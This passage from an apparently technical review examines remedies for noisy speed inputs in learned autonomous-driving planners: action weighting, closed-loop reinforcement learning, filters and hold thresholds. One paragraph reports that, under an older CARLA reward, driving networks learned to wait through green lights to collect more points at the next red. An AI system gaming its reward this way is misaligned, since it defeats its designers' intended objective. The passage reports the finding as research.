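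*Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the rarest action in its simulated recordings is pulling away after a light turns green. With weighting, the planner committed no infractions in its training town, while the unweighted version averaged a driving score of 81.

*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules to weight moments in real recordings. A moment counts as a launch if the car is slower than 1 m/s and the human then keeps accelerating for long enough. Other rules pick out braking and strong acceleration. Rarer events get larger weights, up to 15 times normal, and rescaling keeps the average weight at 1 so that training doesn't accidentally speed up.

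They combine this weighting with extra training on traffic lights and stop lines. The combined planner overshot the stop line at 6.8% of red lights, down from 7.3%, but planned false stops at 3.9% of green lights, up from 3.2%. With the traffic-light training alone, the false-stop rate was 4.0%, so the weighting doesn't seem to have caused the increase. All these results are open-loop.

Neither study looked at false starts, where a weight on launches could do harm. In the worked example of the queue, the chance of departing was 5% at a speed reading of 0 and rose to 90% at 0.4 m/s, and the plan covered 20 m times that chance. If every departure counts 15 times, a true chance $p$ becomes

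$$q=\frac{15\,p}{1+14\,p}$$

At a reading of 0, the planner now assigns departure a 44% probability and plans to move 8.8 m instead of 1 m. At 0.05 m/s it plans to move 14.7 m. An error of 0.05 m/s therefore moves the end of the plan by 5.9 m, compared with 2.1 m before weighting and 0.4 m by the yardstick. This assumes the planner's cues stay the same, but the weighting would probably also make it rely more on the car in front, which would make the two cases easier to tell apart.

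### Training on the planner's own driving

With reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error instead of copying recorded actions. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that drives in a simulator and varies its actions at random. An algorithm called PPO then gradually raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The network therefore trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, and an action that causes trouble two seconds later still lowers the reward.

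The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\mathrm{RC}_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

where $\mathrm{RC}_t$ is the share of the route completed in that step, each $p_{i,t}$ is a factor below 1 for faults such as speeding, and $T$ is a penalty for a collision or for running a red light. A serious fault also ends the drive, so no more reward can follow.

Jaeger and colleagues chose this reward partly because an older one caused a failure that looks like inertia. The older reward gave the car points for standing still at a red light. Lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so some networks learned to wait through the green phase and collect more points at the next red. These networks trained without human recordings, which shows that a car can learn to stay stopped without any skew in driving data.

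CaRL needed a lot of simulated driving to train. It used 300 million steps in CARLA, which took a week on eight GPUs, and 500 million in nuPlan. At 10 steps a second, the nuPlan training amounts to about 14,000 hours, more than ten times the human driving in the dataset. CaRL kept most of its score when other researchers disturbed its commands. However, it trained with exact positions and speeds, and practice at correcting real deviations does not train a planner to discount false readings.

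Canevaro and colleagues instead calculate the reward from the human recordings. The closer their DriveMLP network stays to the human's position and speed, the higher the reward. The table compares the scores from this training and from behaviour cloning, both with replayed traffic.

| Network and training | Without ego state | With ego state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, behaviour cloning | 54.9 | 53.6 |
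| Transformer, behaviour cloning | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Simple network, closed-loop training | 78.8 | 90.4 |

Giving a planner its own motion (the ego state) as input hurts its performance if it was trained only to imitate recordings, but adds nearly 12 points if it was trained by driving in closed loop. Hiding or removing the ego state therefore seems to work around a weakness of behaviour cloning, and would make a planner trained in closed loop perform worse.

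Closed-loop training also takes less computation here than CaRL's figures suggest. Training DriveMLP took about 112 GPU-hours, 4.7 times as much as cloning the same network but less computation than some larger imitation planners need. The gain depends on the starting point. The method raised the reactive score only from 77.0 to 78.3 when applied to PlanTF's encoder, perhaps because perturbation and dropout had already provided much of the benefit.

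It probably would not stop a car from lurching in a queue. The position part of the reward divides the car's distance from the human by the sum of a small constant and the distance the human moved in that step. If the human is standing still and the car has stopped half a metre away, this part is close to zero whatever the car does. The speed part is $0.3\,e^{-|\Delta v|/4}$, where $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed in m/s. Rolling at 0.2 m/s while the human stands still lowers the speed part by only 0.015, and the maximum total reward is 1.

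DriveMLP's results in stationary traffic are also mixed. With replayed traffic, it scores 97.5, slightly below the 98.2 of Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation. On hard scenarios with reactive traffic, it leads 83 to 72. Over all scenarios with replayed traffic, DriveMLP met the comfort limits in 87% of drives and Diffusion Planner in 92%.

Other methods start from a finished imitation planner and correct it on its own driving. In *Validity Learning on Failures*, Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024) let a planner drive through recorded scenes until it fails, which includes getting stuck or driving uncomfortably. Nobody knows what a human would have done in those situations, but the recording shows where everyone else went, so a program can check which of the planner's candidate trajectories would have been safe and legal. Further training raises the total probability of those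 valid candidates, and is mixed with ordinary imitation so that the planner does not forget what it learned from human driving.

On Bench2Drive, this raised the driving score from 60.0 to 77.3. Training with the same objective on the expert's recordings left the score at 60.0, so the improvement came from the situations in which the planner had failed.

For camera-based planners, every simulated step also requires realistic images. *OPTED* (2026) avoids much of this rendering by using a teacher that needs no rendered images to guide the camera-based planner in the situations that planner reaches. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the original planner's trajectory and learns only a correction to it. *AXE* (2026) freezes an imitation planner with 48 million parameters and trains about half a million added ones. Its trajectory selection does not account for comfort, so the ride can be less smooth than human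 driving. A method that rewards only safety and progress could improve a planner's score without removing the lurch.

### Filters and hold thresholds

A filter can reduce noise in the speed input without retraining the planner. The simplest filter averages the last $n$ speed readings. If their errors are independent, the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but the average lags by $(n-1)/2$ time steps. With five readings at 10 Hz, noise of 0.2 m/s falls to 0.09 m/s and the lag is 0.2 seconds. Cutting the noise tenfold would take 100 readings and add about 5 seconds of lag.

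When the queue moves off and the car accelerates at 1 m/s², the delay makes the averaged speed 0.2 m/s too low, an error as large as the noise the filter was meant to remove. If the planner's past positions are unfiltered, they also contradict the filtered reading by implying a higher speed. Designers can apply the same filter to the training data so that the planner is trained on this mismatch.

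Averaging helps much less when errors change slowly. If each error has a correlation of 0.82 with the one before, averaging five readings reduces the noise by only 14%. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset at all.

Engineers can also smooth the output, which seems to be the purpose of the velocity-smoothing option in Autoware Foundation's planner. Smoothing the speeds along a single plan removes jerks within that plan, but it doesn't prevent one plan from covering 1 m and the next from covering 13 m. Reducing those jumps requires averaging or comparing successive plans.

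More elaborate methods compute a new trajectory from the planner's output. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the planner VAD unchanged and treats its plan as a suggestion. An optimiser searches for nearby trajectories that make progress, and a check rejects those that come too close to other road users. On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9 and collisions fell from 117 to 97. The check depends on predictions of other vehicles, so a wrong speed for the car in front could cause errors in both the check and the planner.

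A hold threshold is a rule that keeps the brakes on until the plans clearly show the car moving off. For example, the car might stay put until five plans in a row each cover more than 3 m. Suppose noise pushes one plan in ten over that limit, independently of the others. A rule that needs only one such plan would release the brakes by mistake after about a second on average, while a rule that needs five in a row would do so about once in three hours. But if the false reading lasts half a second or more, all five plans can be wrong together, and the rule gives little protection.

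Waiting for five plans delays a real departure by about 0.4 seconds after the first plan that passes the limit. If the car then accelerates just as the one in front did, the gap at 5 m/s is 2 m longer than without the delay. A rule like this can also bring back the inertia problem. A planner that averages "stay" and "go" may begin a real departure with a plan of only 2 m, and the brakes then keep the car from gaining the speed that would have lengthened the plan. A safer rule would also release the brakes when the gap ahead has grown by a metre or so, a condition that doesn't depend on the ego car's speed.

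### Tests with small input errors

Few of these remedies have faced a small false reading. The table lists the most relevant test for each.

| Remedy | Most relevant test | Small false readings? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed examples | Recovery from real offsets, driving scores | no |
| Hiding motion in training | Gradients in one left turn, driving scores | in one scene |
| Removing the ego state | Collisions and comfort in simulation | no |
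| Weighting changes of action | Completed drives, open-loop errors | no |
| Closed-loop training | Noisy commands with correct readings | no |
| Optimising the planner's output | Driving scores | no |

We can calculate how averages and hold thresholds affect a given kind of noise, but how well they work in a real queue depends on how the errors behave there. AdaptiveAD, which separates the ego state from the scene, was tested with false speeds, but those speeds were wrong by half or more.

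None of these methods directly adds what the loss for behaviour cloning lacks, a penalty for large differences between the plans for two nearly equal inputs. For speed, such a penalty could be

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert \pi_\theta(v+\delta)_T-\pi_\theta(v)_T\rVert-T\,|\delta|\bigr)$$

where $\delta$ is a small change in the speed reading $v$ and everything else stays fixed. It leaves alone any response within the yardstick. In the queue example, a change of 0.2 m/s moves the end of an 8-second plan by 8.5 m, of which the yardstick allows 1.6 m, so the penalty would be 6.9 m. The planner would also respond less when the 0.2 m/s is real, and would then pull away late unless it had learned to watch the car in front.
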